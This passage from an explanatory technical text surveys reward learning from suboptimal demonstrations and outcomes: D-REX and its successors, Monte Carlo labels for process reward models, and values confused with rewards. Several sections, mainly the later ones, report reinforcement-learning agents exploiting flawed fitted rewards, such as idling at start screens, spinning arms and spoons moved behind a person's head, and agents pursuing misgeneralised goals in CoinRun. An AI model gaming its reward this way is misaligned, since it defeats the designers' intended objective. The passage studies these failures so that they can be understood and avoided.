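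Each D-REX score is the best of three training runs with different random seeds, averaged over 20 plays. Brown and colleagues chose the best seed by its true return, which an engineer who needed D-REX would not know. The results also varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1,574 around Hopper's average of 2,072.

The control, a constant reward of 1 per step, tests whether D-REX learned only to prolong its runs, since run length can act as a hidden label. Agents trained on the constant reward beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so staying alive may account for much of D-REX's success in those games. It can't explain D-REX's success in Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can survive indefinitely by doing nothing. Agents trained on the constant reward scored 0 and 1 in those games, while D-REX learned to play both. The control wasn't run on Hopper, and this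 gap matters more because Kostrikov and colleagues had already done fairly well on that robot with a constant reward.

Brown and colleagues also had to keep D-REX from rewarding mere survival, because some agents sat at a game's start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely. They added four runs of doing nothing to each game's data and ranked them last. This ranking is a small human judgement, which D-REX was designed to avoid, and they acknowledge that it builds some knowledge of the task into the reward.

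### Noise that does uneven damage

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores the distances between them. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) shows how this can distort the learned scores. Take three runs with 0, 50 and 100 per cent noise. Minimising D-REX's loss puts the middle run's total score exactly halfway between the other two. If the middle run has 1 per cent noise instead, its total is still halfway, although it should be almost as good as the noise-free run.

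Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five robot tasks and measured the true returns. As noise increased, the returns followed an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness depended on the task. This curve fitted the returns with an average R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.812 for D-REX's assumption. However, these methods start from poor policies, which may not follow the same curve.

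Their method, SSRR, uses such a curve in place of a measured outcome. An imitation algorithm first produces a policy and a rough reward from the poor runs. SSRR adds noise to the policy, totals the rough reward over each noisy run, and fits an S-shaped curve σ(ε) to these totals. It then fits a new reward by least squares, as in return decomposition, minimising the average of

(S_i − σ(ε_i))²,

where S_i is again the sum of the step scores and ε_i is the noise level of run i. The curve smooths out errors in the rough reward. But the rough reward comes from an algorithm that scores the demonstrations above other behaviour, so it can't reveal that the demonstrator had the wrong idea.

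| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For each method, Chen and colleagues trained on whichever of five fitted rewards correlated best with the true reward, so this comparison also relied on the true reward, which an engineer would not have. Part of SSRR's advantage came from how the noisy runs were generated rather than from the curve. On Hopper, D-REX's reward correlated at −0.02 with the true reward when the noisy runs came from a simple copy, and at 0.88 when they came from a policy that the imitation algorithm had trained with noise. The same change raised SSRR's correlation from −0.05 to 0.94. On Ant, it helped SSRR but cut D-REX's correlation from 0.62 to 0.20.

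With SSRR, a real robot arm also learned a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. The arm succeeded in 75 per cent of its attempts, and its successful shots were 32 per cent faster than the demonstrations.

The same researchers later pointed out that the damage from noise depends on when it is added. If a robot stands idle for the first two seconds, random actions during those seconds barely matter, while the same number during a manoeuvre could ruin the run. Instead of adding noise, their method in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), called S3RR, trains several policies and makes some of them worse by giving them fewer demonstrations, a smaller network or a stronger penalty on the network's weights.

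The results varied widely. On HalfCheetah, the weight penalty led to a return of 8,022, nearly three times SSRR's. On Ant, all three handicaps led to returns of about 950, below the best demonstration's 1,559 and far below SSRR's 3,944. A larger handicap did not always produce worse behaviour. The policy performed well with the weight penalty at 1 or 100 but acted randomly at 10. Using fewer demonstrations gave rewards that correlated with the true reward at about 0.94 on both robots, yet the policies trained on them did worse than the best demonstration. A good correlation over a set of test runs is evidently not enough to make a reward safe to train on.

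Another method, LERP, keeps D-REX's noisy runs but weights each pair of runs by the difference in their noise levels. Huo, Wang and Xu, in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, report that it outperformed earlier methods on robot and Atari tasks. They also derive a condition for beating the demonstrator that, unlike Theorem 1, does not require the reward to be a weighted sum of features. As in Theorem 1, the condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator performs poorly and the learned reward is close to the true one.

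More recent work uses noise to check reward functions produced by other means. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write several reward functions as code, then chooses between them without training a policy on each. A good reward function should rate an expert's run above the other runs in the log, and above copies of the expert's run with random errors added to the recorded observations and actions. The robot doesn't have to do anything new, because only the recording is changed. *PROF* adds no noise to the last step of each copy, because changing it could turn a success into a failure or the reverse. This protects the outcome when it depends on the last step, but a crucial step in the middle gets the same noise as any other. A reward function that merely penalised jerky readings might also pass the test against noisy copies.

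Some ranking errors do much more harm than others. T-REX tolerated having about 15 per cent of pairs in the wrong order on Hopper, but Brown and colleagues created those errors by swapping neighbouring runs in the ranking, which tend to be similar in quality, so confusing them does little harm. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares errors that follow different patterns. On two simulated robots, policies still learned fairly well with up to 40 per cent noise when the errors were between runs with similar raw measurements. When the errors were between runs that a neural network had encoded as similar, returns dropped in every environment at most noise levels. The errors in a noise ranking also follow a pattern, because every run starts from the same policy's behaviour.

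### A policy that is wrong in the same way every time

Random actions can improve a policy that is worse than random. The S3RR paper gives the example of a simulated cheetah that is supposed to run forward. A random policy is expected to stay roughly where it is, while a policy that runs backwards does worse. Adding noise to the backward runner would slow it down and so raise its return. D-REX would still rank the fastest backward run first, so the new policy would learn to run backwards.

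The appendix to the D-REX paper contains a formula that shows when this happens. Suppose there are n possible actions, only one is best in each state, and the copy picks it with probability β. With noise ε, the probability of a wrong action is

(1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε (n − 1) / n.

With four actions and β = 0.6, the probability of a mistake rises from 0.40 without noise to 0.75 with only noise. With β = 0.1, it falls from 0.90 to 0.75. More noise means more mistakes only if β is greater than 1/n, meaning that the copy picks the best action more often than chance. Brown and colleagues assume that n is large, which simplifies the formula to 1 − β(1 − ε). This increases with noise for any β above 0, so it misses the case where noise reduces mistakes. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad and assumes that β is the same in every state.

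LERP's theory excludes the problem by assumption. Huo and colleagues model a demonstrator who misjudges the reward of each action by a random amount that averages zero. Such a demonstrator picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(λ Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the best return available after that action and λ is larger for a more accurate demonstrator. The best action is always the most probable one, however small λ is. This model suits a careless demonstrator who roughly understands the task, but it can't represent one who consistently prefers the wrong thing.

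The courier example illustrates both kinds of policy. The careful copy treads on a flower bed in 1 step out of 10, as before, and a careless copy does so in 9 out of 10. The table gives averages for 10-step runs, again ignoring falls.

| Copy | Noise | Distance (metres) | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0% | 11 | 6 |
| Careful | 50% | 13 | −2 |
| Careful | 100% | 15 | −10 |
| Careless | 0% | 19 | −26 |
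| Careless | 50% | 17 | −18 |
| Careless | 100% | 15 | −10 |

D-REX ranks the careful copy's runs correctly and the careless copy's runs backwards. An engineer who checked these rankings against the odometer would misjudge both. With more noise, the careful copy travels farther, so its correct ranking looks wrong, while the careless copy travels less far, so its backwards ranking looks correct.

The careless copy violates D-REX's assumption that the policy beats random play, so it falls outside the method's stated scope. But it is hard to know whether the assumption holds. Brown and colleagues used the true returns to select demonstrators that were significantly better than random play, so their experiments don't show what happens with worse ones.

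A policy can also beat random overall and still have one bad habit. Suppose the copy takes 9 clear steps and always cuts one corner across a flower bed, for an intended return of 6, while a random policy takes 3 clear steps and falls, for a return of 3. D-REX correctly ranks the copy's run first, but it fits its reward to excerpts. If we cut both runs into three-step excerpts, the only ones that differ from the rest are those that include the bed step. These all come from the better run, so the fitted reward is higher for the bed than for clear floor, and a robot trained on it would seek out flower beds to walk on. Adding noisy runs would correct this only if random actions took the robot onto the beds more often than its own habit did.

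## How the score depends on the policy that gathered the data

A ranking based on how much noise was added to a policy reflects that policy's habits. A score fitted to measured outcomes can also reflect the weaknesses of the policy that gathered the data, even when every measurement is accurate and the log is very large. This usually happens because the score is a value, which depends on how a particular policy acts, rather than a reward.

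### A bridge and a detour

Suppose the courier robot reaches a junction between a bridge and a detour. If it crosses the bridge, it covers another 10 metres, but under the policy that gathered the data it falls off half the time, and those runs count as 0. If it takes the detour, it always covers another 6 metres. Engineers label each logged state with the distance the robot covered after it in that run, then fit a network to the labels by least squares. The best prediction for a state is the average of its labels, so the start of the bridge scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the start of the detour scores 6.

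Both numbers are correct for the policy that gathered the data. But the bridge is the better choice for any policy that crosses it safely more than 60 per cent of the time, and a policy that does so 95 per cent of the time would average 9.5 metres there. Collecting more runs with the old policy would only make the estimate of 5 more precise.

A fit to run totals can avoid this mistake. It could match the same log with a score of 10 for reaching the far side of the bridge, 6 for finishing the detour and 0 for everything else. These scores are rewards, and they don't depend on how well the robot walks. Predicting the final outcome from each intermediate state gives values instead, which combine the worth of the far side with how badly the robot walked under the old policy. Protecting the queen in chess, an example from *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), matters only because it helps to win,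 and how much it helps depends on who is playing.

A log often contains runs from several policies, and the fitted value is then the value of their mixture. *Value from Observations* (Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2025) combines expert recordings with a robot's own attempts and treats the result as one "virtual policy", in which the expert's share varies from state to state. In the courier example, suppose half the recorded bridge crossings came from an expert who succeeds 95 per cent of the time and half from the robot, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The bridge then scores 7.25, although the expert averages 9.5 on it and the robot averages 5. Because 7.25 is higher than the detour's 6, a robot that chooses by score would take the bridge, even though the detour is better for it.

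### Using a value as a reward

Suppose a new policy receives the fitted value as its reward at every step, and the value depends only on the robot's position. A robot that finishes the detour in three steps collects 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. One that stays at the entrance for 10 steps covers no distance but collects 60, because every step counts the same future 6 metres again.

A small amount of this double counting can ruin a policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a world with three states. An agent that tries to leave the first state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then enters an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1, and can stay there or move to the goal. The goal has a large reward M, and the agent returns from it to the first state.

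With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.19 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns −1, the worst possible average. Suppose a fitted score is right everywhere except that it gives the intermediate state +1, because the goal usually comes next. Under this score, staying there averages 1 per step and moving on averages 0.21, so training on it produces an agent that stays, which is the worst policy.

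Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed share of value mixed into the reward, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their theorem uses the value under the best policy, so the failure doesn't depend on poor data, which can only add more errors. They attribute the mixing to people choosing between clips partly by what they expect to happen next. The math is the same if the mixing comes from predicting outcomes.

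In the example, the agent can't visit the rewarding state often, and it can easily remain in a state that only leads there. Marklund and colleagues expect these two properties to matter more widely. Many real tasks have both, since finishing the task usually ends the run. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 experiment, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

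Rewarding the change in value avoids the double counting. If the data-gathering policy chose each route half the time, the junction has a value of 5.5. If the value at the end of a run is set to the distance covered, the changes add up to 4.5 for a run that crosses the bridge, −5.5 for one that falls, and 0.5 for one that takes the detour. A policy that crosses safely on 95 per cent of its attempts averages 0.95 × 4.5 − 0.05 × 5.5 = 4.0 on the bridge, so training on whole runs still favours the bridge, even though the values came from a policy that should have avoided it. This is potential-based shaping again, and it works only if the final value is the true outcome.

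### One step of improvement

A value fitted to a poor policy can still show how to improve that policy. The usual measure is the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the return expected after action a if the old policy takes over afterwards. At the junction, the bridge has an advantage of 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 and the detour 6 − 5.5 = 0.5. If the advantages are accurate, a policy that shifts towards actions with positive advantages does at least as well as the old one. Here it would always take the detour and average 6 metres instead of 5.5.

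This gain is real but falls far short of 9.5. The same round of training might also improve the robot's footing on the bridge, but the bridge would keep its score of 5 until someone recorded new crossings. Engineers therefore have to alternate between improving the policy and refitting the value. The robot also has to keep trying the bridge occasionally, because it records no new crossings if it always takes the detour.

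### Grading a step of reasoning by where it leads

The score depends on the policy in the same way when language models solve mathematics problems. Here, a run is a written solution, a step is a line or short paragraph, and the outcome is whether the final answer matches the known one. Researchers call a function that scores the steps a process reward model.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure it, a language model called the completer writes N continuations from that step, and a program checks their final answers. The step then gets one of two labels:

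soft label = (number of right answers) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one answer is right, and 0 otherwise

If three out of eight answers are right, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Both are called Monte Carlo labels because they come from random sampling. The soft label estimates the value of the partial solution when the completer is the policy.

Neither label can distinguish a wrong step from a correct step in a hard problem if the completer reaches the right answer equally often from both. Suppose it does so 10 per cent of the time. Both steps then have an average soft label of 0.1, and each has a 34 per cent chance of a hard label of 1 with four continuations and a 57 per cent chance with eight. Sampling more continuations therefore makes the soft label more precise but gives more wrong steps a hard label of 1. On 160 steps labelled by hand, Math-Shepherd's hard labels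 were 86 per cent accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, apparently because more wrong steps were labelled 1.

The labels were still good enough to improve a model. Math-Shepherd trained a scorer on hard labels from eight continuations per step, then used its scores as rewards for Mistral-7B, a small language model. Accuracy rose from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on the harder MATH set. Rewards from a scorer that graded only whole solutions gave 81.8 and 31.3 per cent.

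In Math-Shepherd, the scorer became less useful after reinforcement learning changed the model. Before that training, choosing the highest-scoring of 256 solutions solved 37.3 per cent of a sample of MATH problems, while choosing the most common answer solved 35.1 per cent. Afterwards, the highest-scoring solution was correct for 41.1 per cent of the problems and the most common answer for 42.3 per cent. Math-Shepherd suggests that the original scorer may have been too weak to supervise the improved model, and leaves repeated rounds of reinforcement learning for future work.

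### The Qwen comparison

On MATH, *Math-Shepherd* found that its labels worked better than PRM800K, the human-labelled data from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The paper notes that its own dataset was four times as large, and that the solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4 and differed from those of the models tested. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, made a broader comparison and found that Monte Carlo labels generalised worse than other kinds.

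Four 7-billion-parameter scorers were trained, each on a different set of labels. In the first test, ProcessBench, a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. It gets a high score only if it does well on both flawed and flawless solutions. In the second test, the scorer picks one of eight solutions to a problem, and the table gives the percentage of its picks that have the right answer.

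| Source of step labels | Labelled examples | Finding the first error | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The smallest set, labelled by people, was the best for finding errors, and its relative performance improved as problems got harder. On GSM8K, the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels scored 74.0 and the human labels 68.2, but on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH the scores were 19.8 and 44.3. Although people had labelled only MATH problems, their labels carried over to harder material much better.

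Zhang and colleagues explain that whether a step is correct depends on the solution so far, whereas a Monte Carlo label estimates what a particular completer will do next. The completer can reach a right answer from a wrong step or fail after a correct one, and a scorer trained on these labels learns both kinds of error.

The ranking is almost reversed in the last column, although the differences there are small and none of the four scorers beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2. This test picks one of eight solutions and checks only its final answer, so a scorer is not penalised for accepting flawed reasoning that leads to the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models often produce such solutions, especially on hard problems. Among solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8 per cent of cases, and the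 one trained on human labels in 38.2 per cent.

The difference between correctness and value also affects how to combine the scores for the steps of a solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying them is reasonable. But if each score is a value, it already takes the earlier steps into account. A solution whose steps have values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 has a 90 per cent chance of ending well, and the product, 0.315, is meaningless. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked much better for scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels, and worse for the others.

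Their remedy was to keep a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a judging language model agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60 per cent of the data, but training on the rest worked about as well as training on all the judge's labels. Their released 7-billion-parameter scorer, trained on more data with the same filter, reached 73.5 on ProcessBench and beat the majority vote.

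Hard labels did clearly better than soft ones after filtering. Zhang and colleagues argue that a correct step should have a label of 1 even if the completer often fails later. They got the best results by labeling a step wrong only if all eight continuations failed. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) instead trains on soft labels from about 200,000 solutions, on the grounds that a label near 0.5 reflects real uncertainty and should have less influence.

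### Correctness or progress

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the labels change with the completer by comparing hard labels from seven completers with human judgements of the same kind of steps. The labels' F1 score ranged from 0.52 to 0.70, and larger completers did not produce more reliable labels. Labels from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters were right 65.5 per cent of the time, against 63.1 per cent for a general model with 32 billion. A capable model may produce worse labels because it corrects mistakes in earlier steps, so the labels miss them.

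Xie and colleagues therefore use a language model to check whether a successful continuation explicitly corrected the step. If it did, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. They train a scorer on the corrected labels, then replace any label that differs greatly from the scorer's prediction and train again. The ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 with the first correction and 57.4 with both, about the same as the Qwen team got from human labels. But the labels no longer come from outcomes alone, because they also depend on a language model's check of the reasoning.

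This effort makes sense if a score should measure correctness. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that a score for training a policy should instead measure progress, meaning the change in the chance of a right answer. A model may need a redundant or even incorrect step to find a solution, and how useful that step is depends on what comes next. Its method rewards the model for right answers and adds a bonus proportional to each step's advantage.

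The advantage is measured under a separate policy, called the prover. Using the model's own advantages would add nothing, since ordinary training on outcomes already estimates them. A very weak prover fails after almost any step and a very strong one succeeds after almost any step, so neither can be used to tell which steps helped.

A prover of the right strength can be built from the model itself by letting it try K times and keep a right answer if it finds one. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Take two possible steps after which the model succeeds 5 and 2 per cent of the time:

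| Attempts K | Success after the better step | Success after the worse step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Setlur and colleagues tested the idea on models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, treating the policy behind a value, previously a source of error, as something to choose. Compared with a scorer for whole solutions, their step scores made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient and more than 6 per cent more accurate. Earlier automatic step scores had gained only 1 or 2 per cent.

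Researchers still use "process reward model" for scores of both correctness and value, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes before choosing correctness. *AgentPRM* (2025) chooses value for language models that carry out tasks, and trains its scorer on both the chance of eventual success and the progress between steps. *FunPRM* (2026) applies Monte Carlo labels to computer programs. Sampling still takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 continuations in total. *SCAN* (2025) treats this computation and the noise in the labels as the method's two main problems.

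PRIME, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learns step scores from labels on whole answers. This avoids the extra sampling, but two scorers of this type got only about 31 on ProcessBench in the Qwen team's tests, the same as Math-Shepherd's. Other methods calculate credit for each step directly from a group of attempts, without fitting a scorer. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes this as less open to exploitation during training than a learned score. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) moves away from outcomes by adding credit from a general-purpose model that judges the step itself.

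Adding up the scores can fail even when they measure correctness. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a scorer on human labels and found that using the sum of its scores as the return made training collapse almost immediately. Using the lowest remaining score worked much better, since one wrong step is enough to spoil a solution.

### Robots that learn from their own attempts

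*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses a fitted value to improve robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The method starts from a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with a person stepping in to correct it, and each attempt gets one label for success or failure.

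These labels come from human raters, who judge several aspects of an attempt, and the company combines their answers into a verdict. The method therefore does not strictly count as learning without human judgement, although the calculation would be the same if a sensor provided the label.

Each step has a reward of −1, a successful ending 0 and a failed ending a large negative number. A network learns to predict the remaining return from every recorded moment, so for a successful run the value is minus the number of steps left. Suppose the network predicts 200 more steps at one moment and 120 more after another 50 steps. The advantage of what the robot did in between is

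−50 − 120 + 200 = 30,

so it saved 30 steps compared with what the value predicted. With 180 steps still to go, the advantage would be −30.

Amin and colleagues use this value to label each action as having a positive or negative advantage, rather than as a reward. They always label human corrections as positive. They then train the policy to imitate all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, it receives the "positive" label, so it favours the kinds of action that did better than usual. In theory, a policy built this way is at least as good as the mixture of policies that gathered the data.

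After each round of attempts, Amin and colleagues refit the value to all the data collected so far and retrain the policy. Practice more than doubled the robot's successful tasks per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. In a separate test with a strict rule for how a T-shirt's collar should lie, two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97 per cent without human corrections. Box assembly slowed after the first round, then its rate doubled in the second. They acknowledge that the robot explores little beyond what chance and human corrections lead it to try. This is reasonable when the first policy is already fairly good, but with so little exploration the courier would keep taking its detour.

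Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, do turn outcomes into a reward for each step. They train a classifier to tell the steps of successful runs from those of failed ones. If w₊ and w₋ are how often an action in a given state appears in each group, the reward is

r = outcome + λ · log(w₊ / w₋),

with a limit on the size of the logarithm. An action that makes up 6 per cent of the steps in successful runs and 2 per cent in failed runs gets λ log 3 = 1.1λ, and one with the opposite pattern gets −1.1λ.

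By Bayes' rule, w₊ / w₋ is the odds of success after the action divided by the odds of success overall. The bonus is therefore closely related to a value, and it depends on the policies that produced the runs. Tsao and colleagues prove that if the environment is deterministic, the bonus still leads to a policy that is also best for the original outcome, whichever policies produced the runs. In such an environment, an action that has led to success once can do so again. The proof doesn't cover environments with randomness, such as one with a slippery bridge.

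The method also updates the classifier as the robot practises, adding each new run to the successes or the failures. A version that used only the first successes as good examples did worse. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the full method reached success rates above 80 per cent and learned faster than training on success alone. It also beat several other ways of adding step rewards, including one that ranks runs by outcome. On three tasks in a second simulator, it reached about 90 per cent, while the alternatives barely improved.

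A real robot arm learned to move a toy corn cob into a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth, each with more than 80 per cent success. With only the final outcome as a reward, it did not improve at the first two tasks. The simulators reported success automatically, but a person had to report it for the real arm. The failed runs were also useful, since learning in a simulated task slowed when Tsao and colleagues replaced some of the failures in the classifier's training data with successful runs.

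## When the fitted score and the intended objective diverge

Training a policy on a fitted score moves it towards whatever scores highest, which may not be what the designers wanted. Sometimes a step scores high by accident because the log contains too little evidence about it. In other cases the score predicts the outcome well, but the outcome stops tracking the intended objective once a policy pursues it. More data of the right kind can correct accidental high scores, but it can make a badly chosen outcome more harmful.

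### Steps missing from the log

Run D is the only run in the courier log that crosses a flower bed. Without it, the squared gaps add up to

(10c − 10)² + (6c − 6)² + (3c − 3)²,

which is zero at c = 1 whatever the value of b, the score for a bed step. A score of 0 fits perfectly, and so does 50. The network will still output some number for a bed, depending on its starting weights and on how it generalises from clear floor. If that number is above 1, the trained robot will take every step on the beds. Ten thousand more runs like A, B and C would not help, and neither would the usual check of testing the fit on held-back runs, since those contain no beds either. Unlike the ambiguity left by potential-based shaping, this one changes which policy is best.

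A type of step that is rare in the log can cause as much regret as one that is missing from it. Suppose a much larger log has one bed step in every 1,000, and the fitted score matches the intended reward on clear floor but gives beds 2 instead of −3. The average error is 5 / 1,000 = 0.005 per step, which would look excellent in a test of average error. The best policy under this score takes 10 bed steps and has an intended return of −30, so its regret is 40.

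A short calculation relates the two numbers. Let J_r(π) be the average return of policy π under the intended reward and J_f(π) its average return under the fitted score. Let π* be the best policy for the intended reward and π̂ the best for the fitted score. Since π̂ does at least as well as π* under the fitted score,

regret(π̂) ≤ [J_r(π*) − J_f(π*)] + [J_f(π̂) − J_r(π̂)].

Each bracket is the total error on the steps that one policy takes. It is at most H · C · e, where H is the length of a run, e is the average error on the log, and C is the coverage ratio, which is how often the policy takes a step divided by how often that step appears in the log. For the robot on the flower beds, C is 1,000, so the limit is 10 × 1,000 × 0.005 = 50. A small error on the log therefore guarantees little unless C is also small, and C is infinite for a step that never appears in the log. For this reason,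 *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a fitted reward by the true reward of the policy it produces as well as by its prediction error on the original data.

### Features that accompany success

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how large the difference between error and regret can be in practice. They took policies trained on the true reward of several simulated robot tasks and added varying amounts of noise, as D-REX does. A program then compared the true returns of 52,326 pairs of runs, without any human judgment, and a network learned a reward from the results. An outcome signal that recorded the true return would have given the same labels, so the findings apply directly to ranking by outcome.

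| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success after training on the fitted reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a point | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The bad policies scored higher than the good ones under the fitted reward, so poor training doesn't explain the failures. On the reaching task, the bad policies scored 45.0 and the good ones 3.4.

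The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the data, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This barely affected the ranking of the logged runs, but the trained arm spun much faster than the arm in those runs, and the speed term then dominated its score. In the feeding task, nearly all the runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from in front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth rather than a smaller distance. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

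Removing the irrelevant inputs helped a great deal on the reaching task but not on feeding, where the true reward depends on the misleading input. When the reward network had no information about the food, success at feeding fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy that also lacked this information succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time when it was trained on the true reward. A policy may therefore perform well without some of the information needed to fit its reward function.

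Tien and colleagues also found that good test results could be misleading. One reward network ranked 99.5 per cent of validation pairs correctly but led to worse policies than another that ranked 98.5 per cent correctly. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the original runs (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on runs of policies trained on the fitted reward (0.707 against 0.598). The simulated cheetah was an exception. With at least 7,140 pairs, its fitted reward roughly matched the true one, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. This is encouraging for using distance travelled as an outcome, at least when speed is one of the network's inputs.

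### Training a new policy from scratch

Engineers who fit a score to a finished log have to train a new policy on that score. Research on learning from preferences has more often tested the policy that was trained alongside the reward, which can hide a bad reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2023) therefore froze each fitted reward and trained a new policy on it from random starting weights. The paper also used simulated preferences, with the occasional errors that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

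On the simulated cheetah, McKinney and colleagues trained the original policy for up to 8 million steps while fitting the reward, using the same number of comparisons each time. Longer training improved the original policy but worsened the new policies trained on the fitted reward. They suggest that a well-trained policy fills the data with fast running and leaves few examples of the transition from bad to good, so the reward gives poor guidance to a policy that is just starting to learn. If they are right, data from a poor policy has an advantage early in training, because it covers the behaviour seen then, though it is of little use by the end.

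The cause was clearer in a small grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original policy rarely left that room, so the data contained little information about the outer one, and a single network sometimes gave a square there the highest score. Some policies trained on a single network's scores did much better than the original, but almost as many earned almost no actual reward. Averaging the scores of five separately trained networks removed these failures, because an accidental high score in one network tends to disappear in the average.

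Averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes. Five networks trained on the feeding data could all reward the signed difference, and their average would still reward moving the spoon behind the person's head.

### CoinRun

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward isn't fitted to data. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

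In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the true reward for reaching a coin, with no preferences from people or programs. The coin was at the right-hand end of the level in training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, and the reward did not favour learning one goal over the other. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal.

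Some agents still collect many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

With a fitted score, the same ambiguity arises before any policy is trained. If every logged run that reaches the coin also reaches the end wall, a score for the wall predicts the outcomes just as well as a score for the coin. Even a flawless reinforcement learning algorithm would send the agent to the wall if it were given the wall score. A score can also reward a step on the way to the goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so every key was useful. In test levels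 with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

The remedy is to include examples in which the two explanations conflict, and a few may be enough. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for agents to seek them anywhere. In a maze game, however, agents looking for a piece of cheese relied on its usual location until it was placed over quite a large area. It is hard to tell in advance how much variety a task needs.

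*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a few such examples might not be enough under ordinary training. Suppose one level in 100 has its coin somewhere unusual. An agent that always runs right loses at most 1 per cent of the available reward on average, so a training run that ends within 1 per cent of the optimum can leave the habit in place. On the unusual level, though, the agent's regret may be the coin's full value. The paper proves that a policy with nearly the smallest possible worst-case regret must avoid the wrong goal, while one with nearly the best average reward may still pursue it. To use this result, engineers must generate the unusual levels and record the right reward in them, which they can't do with a finished log.

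### Pessimism about unfamiliar states

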